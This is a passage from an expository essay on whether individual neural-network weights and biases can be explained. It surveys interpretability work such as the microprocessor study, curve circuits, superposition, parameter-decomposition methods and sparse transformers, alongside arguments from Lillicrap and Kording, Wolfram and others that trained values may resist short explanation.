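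Putnam, Yablo and Anderson argue from cases where the higher level of description was already familiar, such as the shape of a peg or the colour of a target. Their arguments explain why such a level is useful once we have it, but we can't infer from them that a given network has one.

### The microprocessor study

Even when a good higher level of description exists, researchers can miss it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, demonstrated this by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely. Its roughly 3,500 transistors form logic gates, the gates form larger units such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these units carry out a program's instructions. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience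 methods would recover this hierarchy from the chip's activity.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports experiments on a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip in which every transistor could be recorded. It treats three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. One experiment disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. A little under half of the transistors made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games. A small group stopped only one game, because each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two digits, and the games differ in which of these jobs they need. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it stops only that game.

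Other methods gave equally misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn, much as some brain cells respond to brightness, but these transistors have no special role in producing brightness. When Jonas and Kording looked for a few patterns that would summarise the whole chip's activity, some of those they found matched real signals, such as the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step. They concluded that the methods had revealed interesting structure in the data but had not meaningfully explained how the chip processes information.

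The experiment has limits as a guide to neural networks. Jonas and Kording tested a selection of methods from neuroscience, and interpretability researchers have since developed others that use their complete access to a network. A researcher who suspected that the chip contained adders could also have designed a much better experiment. But the chip should have been an easy case in one respect, because engineers had built it out of separate parts with clear jobs. In a trained network, researchers don't know in advance whether such parts exist, so when a method finds none, they can't easily tell whether it missed them or there were none to find.

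### Constants in ordinary software

A single number is sometimes the right level of description and can have an interesting explanation. The program for a game on the same chip might contain the number 3 because its designer wanted the player to have three lives. Changing it to 5 would give the player five lives. This explanation is short and complete, and by Yablo's test the exact value is no more specific than it needs to be. Someone recording the transistors could easily miss this explanation.

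The number 3 is easy to explain because the programmer gave it one role and kept other parts of the program from interfering. Training can also produce a number like this, such as the output bias in a classifier with no other parameters. The weight of 0.034 can be explained at its own level only if it also has a fairly separate role. Finding out whether it does requires examining the network, because neither the analogy with molecules nor the philosophy of levels can settle the question.

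## The view that parameters can be explained once divided into the right parts

Researchers who study what roles the parts of a network play often start from an analogy with compiled software. A compiler turns a programmer's code into binary instructions that a processor can run but that people find very hard to read. A skilled engineer can often work backward from the binary to the program. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Chris Olah, 2022) compares a network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the program's memory.

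If the analogy holds, a weight of 0.3 should make sense once we know which part of the computation it belongs to, just as the number of lives does in the video game. But nobody wrote the network's program, so researchers have to both find such parts and show that they exist.

### Curve detectors written by hand

The best early evidence came from InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. One of its early layers contains a family of units that respond to curved edges, each at a different angle. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata et al., 2021) traced these units back through the earlier layers. The circuit involves more than 50,000 parameters, but the procedure they carry out can be described in a few sentences. Units near the input detect edges at particular angles. The next layers combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those.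 A curve detector has positive weights from detectors of lines that run along its curve. Many units in a family are roughly rotated copies of each other, so an explanation of one also covers the others.

The researchers then tested their explanation by writing a short program that set every weight in a curve circuit, without training. The handmade units responded to curves much as the learned ones did, and putting them into InceptionV1 restored part of the accuracy that the network lost when its own curve detectors were removed.

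This explains much about a weight. For example, a particular weight is positive because the line lies along the curve. This explanation doesn't determine whether the weight should be 0.3 or 0.25, but the handmade circuit suggests that such small differences often don't matter much.

### Superposition

Curve detectors were a favourable case because each unit had one clear function. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a unit in the same network that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition, which allows a layer to store more features than it has units.

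Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs to keep track of three features. It can give each feature its own pair of activations:

| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU turns the negative totals into zero, so the next layer recovers A perfectly. If B and C occur together, the activations are −1 and 0, and the totals for B and C are only 0.5 each. The arrangement works well when features rarely occur together, which is true of many features in text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on features that rarely occur together and found that the networks learn similar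 arrangements.

Superposition prevents us from interpreting a network one weight at a time. The first unit helps represent all three features, so its weight of −0.5 into the detector for B doesn't mean that the unit represents something that counts against B. Only the pair of weights, −0.5 and 0.87, has a function we can describe.

### Splitting a weight matrix

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for the groups of weights that have a job. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix W and writes it as a sum:

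W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Such a matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. Bushnaq and colleagues call each of these matrices a subcomponent and can group subcomponents from different layers into larger parameter components. The last term, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents do not account for, and the method keeps it small.

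A subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with v, which gives a single number, and adds that multiple of u to the output. So v determines what the subcomponent responds to, and u determines what it adds to the output.

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose four weights are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. One way to split it uses v₁ = (1, 1) with u₁ = (0.2, 0.2), and v₂ = (1, −1) with u₂ = (0.1, −0.1):

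| Weight | First subcomponent | Second subcomponent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to output 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| input 2 to output 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| input 1 to output 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| input 2 to output 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first subcomponent responds to the sum of the inputs and the second to their difference. One weight is 0.3 because the two subcomponents reinforce each other there, and its neighbour is 0.1 because they partly cancel.

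But other pairs of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, such as one made from each column. Which pair is better depends on the data. If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or of (1, −1), the sum-and-difference split needs only one subcomponent at a time, because the other's v multiplied by the input is zero, while the column split always needs both. If instead only one entry of the input were nonzero at a time, the column split would be better.

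VPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. This is how it copes with superposition.

### Testing the split by ablation

The method needs some way to tell which subcomponents an input requires. A separate network estimates a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token. VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a strength

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, its strength can be anything, and the model's output should hardly change. The training of the decomposition penalises high values of g, which pushes the method to find subcomponents that most inputs can do without.

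VPD requires every combination of ablations of the unneeded subcomponents, including partial ones, to preserve the output, because switching them all off together can miss spurious subcomponents that cancel. For example, someone could add two subcomponents to the small example, one with all four weights equal to 5 and the other with all four equal to −5. The matrix stays the same, and removing both changes nothing. But removing only the first changes the output for the input (1, 1) from (0.4, 0.4) to (−9.6, −9.6).

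There are too many combinations to test them all, and testing random ones can miss serious problems. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift some output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. If we keep a random half of them, the shifts mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.5, but keeping only those that shift it up gives an error of 50. VPD searches for these harmful combinations with an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible.

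The first method of this type, from Braun and colleagues in early 2025, stored every component as a full copy of the network's parameters, which took a great deal of memory. The user also had to guess how many components an input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the copies with rank-one subcomponents and the guess with a learned causal importance, but it drew r at random and tested the method only on toy networks with known mechanisms. The main change since that version is the adversary. When the researchers later decomposed a language model without it, they could find ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

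VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are needed for many inputs. The penalty for one subcomponent needed for half of all tokens is larger than the combined penalty for two that are each needed for a quarter. This favors splitting two unrelated computations into separate subcomponents, even when both fit into one rank-one matrix.

This work has not yet explained any biases. The 2025 method treats all the biases as one component that is active on every input. The 2025 paper notes that each layer's biases could become an extra column in the weight matrix, but leaves that for later. The 2026 work splits only weight matrices.

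### A small language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split its 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, into subcomponents. The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On an average token, only 205 had a causal importance above zero, about 2 per cent of those in use.

Whether those 205 are enough depends on how much accuracy one is willing to give up. The researchers compared the original model's loss with that of several reduced versions. They also checked when the original model had reached the same loss during training.

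| Version of the model | Loss | Training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability. The original model had already got down to 2.94 after 12 per cent of its training, so much of what it learned later is missing from the reduced version.

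The decomposition is also less compact than one might infer from the 2 per cent figure. Each subcomponent consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so writing down the 10,000 in use takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million original weights. The saving comes only when we look at one token at a time. The network that estimates causal importance also has roughly 540 million parameters, based on its stated dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

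The adversarial tests gave mixed results. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The adversary produced a divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents wrecks the output. The researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because unused features in a network with superposition always leave a little interference, and an unrestricted adversary can add it all up in one direction. They therefore test with ablations that have to do harm across a whole batch of inputs, and they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

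To test whether the subcomponents make sense, the researchers gave a language model several pieces of text on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The subcomponents did about as well as transcoders, which imitate a layer using many simple units. When each method was trained in its standard way, VPD reproduced the original model better for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the same objective as VPD, but the transcoders then worked badly under conditions that differed from their training, while VPD still worked well.

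More encouragingly, VPD produced 6,500 to 7,000 regularly active subcomponents whether the researchers gave it half the usual capacity or four times as much. This is some evidence that the count reflects the network. Transcoders given more capacity, by contrast, tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, so their count depends on the researcher's settings.

### Computations spread over several heads

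The model has six attention heads in each layer, and each head might seem to be a natural part. The head with the clearest role is in the second layer and directs about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens.

VPD traced much of this behaviour to two subcomponents that span the heads. One belongs to the query matrix, which determines what a token looks for, and the other to the key matrix, which determines what makes an earlier token match. Both are important at almost every token. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query subcomponents had little effect.

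The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they draw attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. So a single computation can use most of the heads in a layer, and those heads can contribute to other computations too. Identifying only the head a weight belongs to may therefore not fully explain the weight.

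### A pronoun and a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced two predictions through the whole model. In one, the model is given "The princess lost" and assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. One path starts at "princess", passes through subcomponents associated with women in the first layer, and reaches the word "lost" through attention in the last layer. Another starts at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns such as "her" and "his". Removing one subcomponent at the end of the first path changes the full model's top prediction to "his".

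Six subcomponents on these two paths are enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the intact model. This doesn't show that the six explain the prediction. When the adversary chose which other subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress paths that lead to other words. A selection of 150 subcomponents is more robust to the adversary, but it still gives "her" only 0.443 under attack, and the researchers didn't try to understand all 150.

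They repeated the analysis with a prince and again found a set of six. Using that set on the sentence about the princess produces "his", which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

The second case is the text "< u , v", after which the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to "v", where it helps to trigger a search for an opening bracket in the third layer. Near the output, two subcomponents have the largest positive effect on ">". Removing both lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046 and makes other closing marks, such as ")", more likely, so the two seem to determine which bracket the model closes rather than whether it closes one.

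These accounts trace how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt. They don't give the function that relates the two, so nobody could run the explanation in place of the model the way Cammarata and colleagues ran their curve circuit.

### Editing a matrix by hand

The test most similar to the handmade curve detectors was a small edit to one subcomponent. The researchers found a third-layer subcomponent that becomes active at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its v, so that it would respond to the same text, and replaced its u with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

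The affected matrix has about 2.4 million weights, and an edit of this kind generally changes all of them. No single weight makes the model produce a smile. The edit is easy to describe in terms of the subcomponent, but very hard to recognize by comparing the old and new matrices entry by entry.

The edit did less well as a practical tool. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a matrix on examples. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour less than the hand edit did. With only 10, LoRA did better than the edit on the nearby text but worse on text in general. They call the result preliminary and say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it.

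### More than one way to divide

If a network consists of certain parts, a good method should find the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same trained model using VPD with different random seeds, then matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but still low. Some transcoders scored as high as 0.81.

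The researchers aren't sure how worrying this is. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. In that case, "this weight is 0.3 because these subcomponents add up to 0.3" could be true of more than one set of subcomponents.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found similar problems in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR and applied common standards for a mechanistic explanation. Several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match the same network. VPD's adversarial test is stricter than many of those standards and would rule out some of the alternatives, as it did with the six subcomponents for "her", but the low agreement between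 seeds suggests that it doesn't rule out enough. Multiple explanations may still be useful if they all correctly predict what happens when someone changes the network.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that the weights alone don't show which of the possible splits the model uses, so they try to narrow the choice by using activations. Their method, ASPD, learns features of the activations and subcomponents of the weights at the same time. Each subcomponent is active only when its matching feature is present, and the active subcomponents together have to reproduce the matrix's output. ASPD can therefore measure error at the matrix, whereas VPD has to judge a subcomponent by its effect on the model's final output.

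ASPD works on much larger models, though mostly on one matrix at a time. Cao and colleagues used an odd-one-out test in which random guessing scores 0.20.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

VPD is no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. On the Qwen matrix, removing chosen ASPD subcomponents also affected the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones, while VPD's chosen subcomponents were no more selective than random ones. Cao and colleagues ran both ASPD and VPD themselves, and VPD's creators might have tuned their method better, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

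Cao and colleagues split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and examined a well-studied behaviour, in which the model should continue a text like "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. ASPD found subcomponents inside those heads that respond to repeated names. Removing one pair of them from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name. Some subcomponents were still too broad, such as one that responded to whatever follows any name, although the task called for a particular name.

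The tradeoff is that nothing in ASPD's training objective makes the subcomponents add up to the original matrix. They only have to imitate what the matrix does on typical text. That may be enough for understanding a behaviour, but VPD's sum comes closer to explaining why a stored weight is 0.3, because it accounts for the whole number.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero during training, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a particular task and examined what was left.

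One task was to close a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit is small enough to describe completely. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another separates single from double. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. At the same loss, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One can say what a particular weight in these smaller circuits is for, much as in the XOR network.

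Making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting text, and sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same quality. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A clear circuit in a sparse model also may not match anything in an ordinary one. The researchers had early results on linking the two, but for now this approach mostly explains weights in networks designed to be interpretable.

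### What the programme has delivered

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability has produced little of practical value despite years of effort by many talented people. They think that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce it to an explanation a person can hold in mind. They point out that, after disappointing results, Google DeepMind moved resources away from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in activations. They would rather start with broad patterns in a model's activations and work down to finer details.

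The work on decomposition only partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott. Accounting for one pronoun took 150 subcomponents in a model thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, and the hand edit performed worse than a standard method. But a year earlier, the same line of research had only handled toy networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott are also mainly concerned with whether interpretability will make AI safer, and a method can explain some weights without doing that. Their point about compression is more relevant here. VPD's short descriptions apply to one token at a time, and nobody has yet combined them into a short description of the whole model.

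Even a perfect decomposition would leave part of the original question open, because it would describe what the parts do but not why training produced them. In the small example, it splits 0.3 into 0.2 + 0.1 but doesn't explain why the first subcomponent has a strength of 0.2. Researchers have connected mechanism and training in a few special cases, such as networks that learn modular addition. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues have suggested, but not yet tried, writing each training update as a combination of subcomponents, which might show whether the update strengthened an existing subcomponent or started to build something new.

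## The view that the values record data and have no short explanation

Predicting text requires knowing a great many separate things, and a language model's weights may be mostly a record of them. Lillicrap and Kording made this argument in 2019. It may explain why it took 150 subcomponents to account for a single pronoun, although a better way of dividing the model might shorten that list.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

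The argument depends on how far a task can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. Nobody knows how many rules a perfect Go player would need. The rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, meaning that after someone learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success.

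The number of possible Go games is little evidence by itself that good play has no short explanation. A game of 800 moves with 100 options at each could go in 10¹⁶⁰⁰ ways. Picking out one of these games takes about 5,300 yes-or-no answers, and a rule that excludes half the games supplies only one answer. But in Nim, players take turns removing counters from piles of any size, and a player who follows one rule about the pile sizes can win from every winnable position. The better evidence about Go is that nobody has found a short way to judge a position.

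Lillicrap and Kording also use the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could work out these facts from general principles. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know a good deal about each. By one estimate, a person learns 1.5 megabytes of information about their own language, about as much as the plain text of a 750-page book. If most of the information in a working model comes from a world full of such facts, the model can't be much simpler than the part of the world it covers.

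Engineers have tried to shrink networks by training small ones to imitate large ones. According to Lillicrap and Kording, as of 2019 networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the small versions were no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models to be possible where there is little to know, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

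Knowledge about Go and knowledge about balloons are hard to compress for different reasons. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a short program could play perfectly by checking every continuation, but it would take too long to finish. Later versions of Google DeepMind's Go program learned only from games against themselves, so their weights contain the results of a long computation and no outside facts except the rules. The facts about balloons don't follow from any short set of rules.

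### Explaining the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording advise researchers to explain the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, but not the trained values. The original papers on AlphaGo and on AlexNet, an influential image classifier, already do this by pointing to the data and documenting everything else in equations that a student can follow. Someone who knows how a network was built and trained can change the method and train something new, but can do little with the weights alone except run the network on its original task. Lillicrap and Kording similarly advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work, since the instructions in DNA are limited to about six billion bits.

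On this view, the explanation for a bias of 0.3 is that a certain recipe, applied to certain data, produced it. Explaining it any further requires replaying the training. But Lillicrap and Kording would count a language for describing trained networks as a success if it let engineers write a powerful image recogniser directly, without training it. Two years later, the handwritten curve detectors in InceptionV1 met this standard for one family of units.

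Lindsay (2020) is more hopeful about short descriptions in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a review of networks that process images. She accepts that labels such as "face detector" are a woefully incomplete account of what a network computes, but she cites one result in which researchers could predict as many as 95 per cent of a model's weights from the other 5 per cent, and others in which networks worked just as well with a fraction of their weights. There is therefore less to explain than the number of parameters suggests. There may still be a great deal, since 5 per cent of 60 million weights is 3 million, and predicting one weight from others doesn't tell us what any of them is for.

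Lindsay also asks whether we are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" as part of any explanation of vision. Statistics about the images might replace the dataset, as Simon and colleagues hope, but the simple correlations that researchers have mostly studied are not enough to recognise objects.

The idea that weights record data can't be taken too literally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. A network that classifies new photographs correctly must therefore have learned some regularities, and regularities allow a shorter description. Lillicrap and Kording can accept this, because their point about heavy tails applies to regularities too. A few may matter often and a vast number only rarely. Chris Olah, whom Ball quotes in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, has suggested that most of a network's features may be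 so rare that researchers can't find them, and compares them to dark matter.

### The dispute over inscrutable matrices

People who worry about AI risk often complain that modern systems consist of giant inscrutable matrices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, made such a remark in 2022. This complaint suggests that a different sort of AI might have been legible. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) asks what that could have been.

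His test case is that tyres are usually black. Writing such facts into the source code would make it absurdly long, because there are many types of tyre, some aren't black, and muddy ones don't look black. A project called Cyc spent decades entering common sense by hand and never produced anything like a modern language model. The alternative is to write a learning algorithm that picks up the facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3 was also produced by a short, clear algorithm.

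Byrnes also doubts that a different format or a smaller model would help much. A diagram with 175 billion arrows between unlabelled causes and effects would be as hard to read as a matrix. A model with 175,000 parameters might be easier to read, but the average adult knows about 20,000 words, so the model would have fewer than nine parameters for each word and everything associated with it.

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, similarly denies that the older approaches were more interpretable. A typical textbook diagram shows that the season affects both rain and the use of sprinklers, that either can wet the pavement, and that a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because a person chose and labelled its five variables. If a computer had learned a similar diagram from data, with a million more variables and no labels,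 someone would still have to find out what each variable stood for.

Some people go further and attribute the difficulty almost entirely to the subject matter. People write about so many things, real and imagined, that any model that predicts their text as well as GPT-4 would need an enormous body of knowledge, whatever kind of model it was. This is plausible, but nobody has built an equally good model of another kind to compare. The subject matter also can't be the only difficulty, because Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations of networks trained on functions as simple as XOR, which require almost no knowledge. Superposition adds to the difficulty by mixing facts together in the same units.

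One reply to Byrnes is that even if an AI had to contain a huge amount of knowledge, it may not have had to store it in the format that deep networks use. Before deep learning, someone could have accepted that an AI would need a billion concepts and still have hoped that its learning algorithm would store each one in a known format and use it in a known way.

AlphaGo is an example of a partly legible system. According to *Limits to Legibility*, anyone can follow AlphaGo's search through possible moves, because it is a sequence of board positions. But the most important part of the system is its network's "feeling" about how promising a position is, which depends on a huge number of past games.

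### Wolfram's stone wall

Byrnes is mainly concerned with how much information a model has to contain. Wolfram (2024) claims in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that the mechanism itself usually has no explanation, even when the task is very simple. Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and software entrepreneur known for his work on simple programs with complicated behaviour. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its result is to run every step.

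Wolfram's evidence comes from models much simpler than ordinary networks. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each row depends on the row before. Each cell follows one of two fixed rules, and the choice of rule for each cell plays the role of a network's weights. He wanted a single black cell to grow into a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps. He changed the rule at one random place at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

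This worked, but most of the solutions were convoluted. A person can design a simple one by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but the random procedure usually doesn't find it. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated behaviour that happens to do what is needed. He compares it to building a wall from stones that are lying around instead of making bricks. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available.

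If Wolfram is right, a weight could be 0.3 only because that value happened to work in combination with all the others. He also infers a general tradeoff from this, because a system that people can understand has to be reducible and so can't use the full power of computation.

The experiments give only weak support for such a broad conclusion. Wolfram trained these grids by random changes, while networks use gradient descent, which might favour different solutions. He also infers irreducibility mostly from how complicated the pictures look. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor gives reason to doubt that inference, since its activity looked confusing even though engineers had designed every part. Curve detectors also show that ordinary training can produce an orderly mechanism.

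Wolfram says that even an irreducible system always contains pockets of reducibility, such as the simple laws that emerge from the motion of many molecules. The smooth loss curves of large networks may be another example. But he doubts that such regularities will necessarily explain how a network processes information, which is also the main worry about aggregate statistics.

### Long contents and simple mechanisms

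A network could hold a vast number of facts and still have a simple way of storing and retrieving them. Similarly, a dictionary contains far too much to summarise, but it is easy to explain how to use one, because the words are in alphabetical order with their meanings beside them.

Suppose a unit with four weights has to remember whether four things are black. Each thing has a code of four numbers, and the unit stores 1 for black and −1 for not black:

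| Object | Code | Stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| tyre | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 |
| coal | ½, −½, ½, −½ | 1 |
| crow | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 1 |
| snow | ½, −½, −½, ½ | −1 |

The weights are the sum of each code multiplied by its fact, which gives 1, 1, 1 and −1. Multiplying the weights by the matching numbers in an item's code and adding the results recovers its fact. For snow this gives ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, and for the other three it gives 1. The method works because any two of these codes, multiplied and added in the same way, give zero, so the facts don't interfere with each other.

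The mechanism is easy to understand, but no weight stores just one fact. If snow were black, the weights would be 2, 0, 0 and 0, so changing one fact changes all four. With a thousand facts, and codes long enough to distinguish them, each weight would be a sum of a thousand terms. Explaining why one of those weights was 0.3 would require the whole list of facts, even though the rule that produced it fits on one line.

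Lillicrap and Kording could therefore be right that the values have no short explanation, even if the search for mechanisms succeeds. Real networks may not store facts this neatly. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which suggests that some facts can be changed individually, but most weights in large models remain unexplained.

### Explanatory optimism

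The limit may lie in human minds. Lillicrap and Kording say that people may never understand a network trained on a complex task, even if a future superhuman AI could. They also acknowledge that they may be too pessimistic, since many things that once seemed impossible turned out to be possible.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a model may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort and a good explanation, but others, called alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability may be fundamentally limited.

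The opposite conjecture is the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, but they don't argue that it is true or define the class of systems.

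They do suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any mind of the same class. But simulating a system is much easier than understanding it. A person with a pencil could do all of a language model's arithmetic. For a model with 175 billion weights, a single token would take about 5,500 years at one multiplication per second, and the person might still not know why the model produced that token.

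Explanatory optimism is also compatible with much of what Lillicrap and Kording say. A reader might understand every article in an encyclopaedia and still be unable to give a short account of the whole. If a network is like that, its concepts need not be alien, but no one person could hold an explanation of its weights in mind.

### Knowledge and goals

People worried about AI risk care more about what a system will try to do than about whether its knowledge can be summarised. In several replies to Byrnes, people point out that an AI could have goals that are simple to state and check even if its picture of the world is incomprehensible. According to one reply, the early plan associated with Yudkowsky relied on this. Researchers would prove that a self-improving AI would keep its original goals, even if nobody could follow its later workings.

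The fact that a model's knowledge needs a long description doesn't imply that its goals are hidden, but today's models may still lack legible goals. Training shapes a language model's knowledge and decisions in the same weights, so its goals aren't stored separately. Goals also depend on knowledge. For example, an AI that aims to protect people has to use its own learned concept of a person, which may differ slightly from ours. It could also behave strangely if it came to believe that everything around it was a simulation. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, questions the hope of making AI safe by writing an elegant algorithm for intelligence.

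The dispute has also reached policy. A US Senate roadmap encouraged committees to consider explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Ball, drawing on Wolfram, replies that rules that require perfect explanations of neural networks are unlikely to age well, although he thinks engineers can make the networks fairly predictable. Regulators can also ask for guarantees that are narrower than a full explanation. For example, a Go program that checks each move against the rules before playing it will never make an illegal move, even if nobody can explain its network. The check works because the rules of Go define illegal moves exactly, but nobody has written an equally exact test for harmful goals.

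## Whether training fixes an individual value

The four views differ on how to explain a bias of 0.3, but they all assume that something made it 0.3. In many networks, the bias could have been 3 and every output would have stayed the same, provided other parameters were changed to match. Two training runs on the same data can also produce networks that behave differently because their starting weights differed very slightly.

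### Reordering and rescaling

Swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of n units has n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) equivalent orderings. The XOR network has two, and the fraud detector in TensorFlow's tutorial, with 16 hidden units, has about 21 trillion. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has layers of 3,072 units (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026, *Interfaces and Modules*), and the number of orderings for one such layer has more than 9,000 digits.

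Reordering only moves a bias of 0.3 to another place in the layer. Rescaling changes the value itself. Suppose a ReLU unit has an input weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 3, so it contributes

3 × max(0, 2x − 1)

to the next layer. Multiply the input weight and the bias by 10 and divide the output weight by 10, and the contribution becomes

0.3 × max(0, 20x − 10)

which is the same for every x. Any positive factor would work as well as 10, so the bias could be any negative number. Nobody can tell from what the unit computes why its bias is −1.

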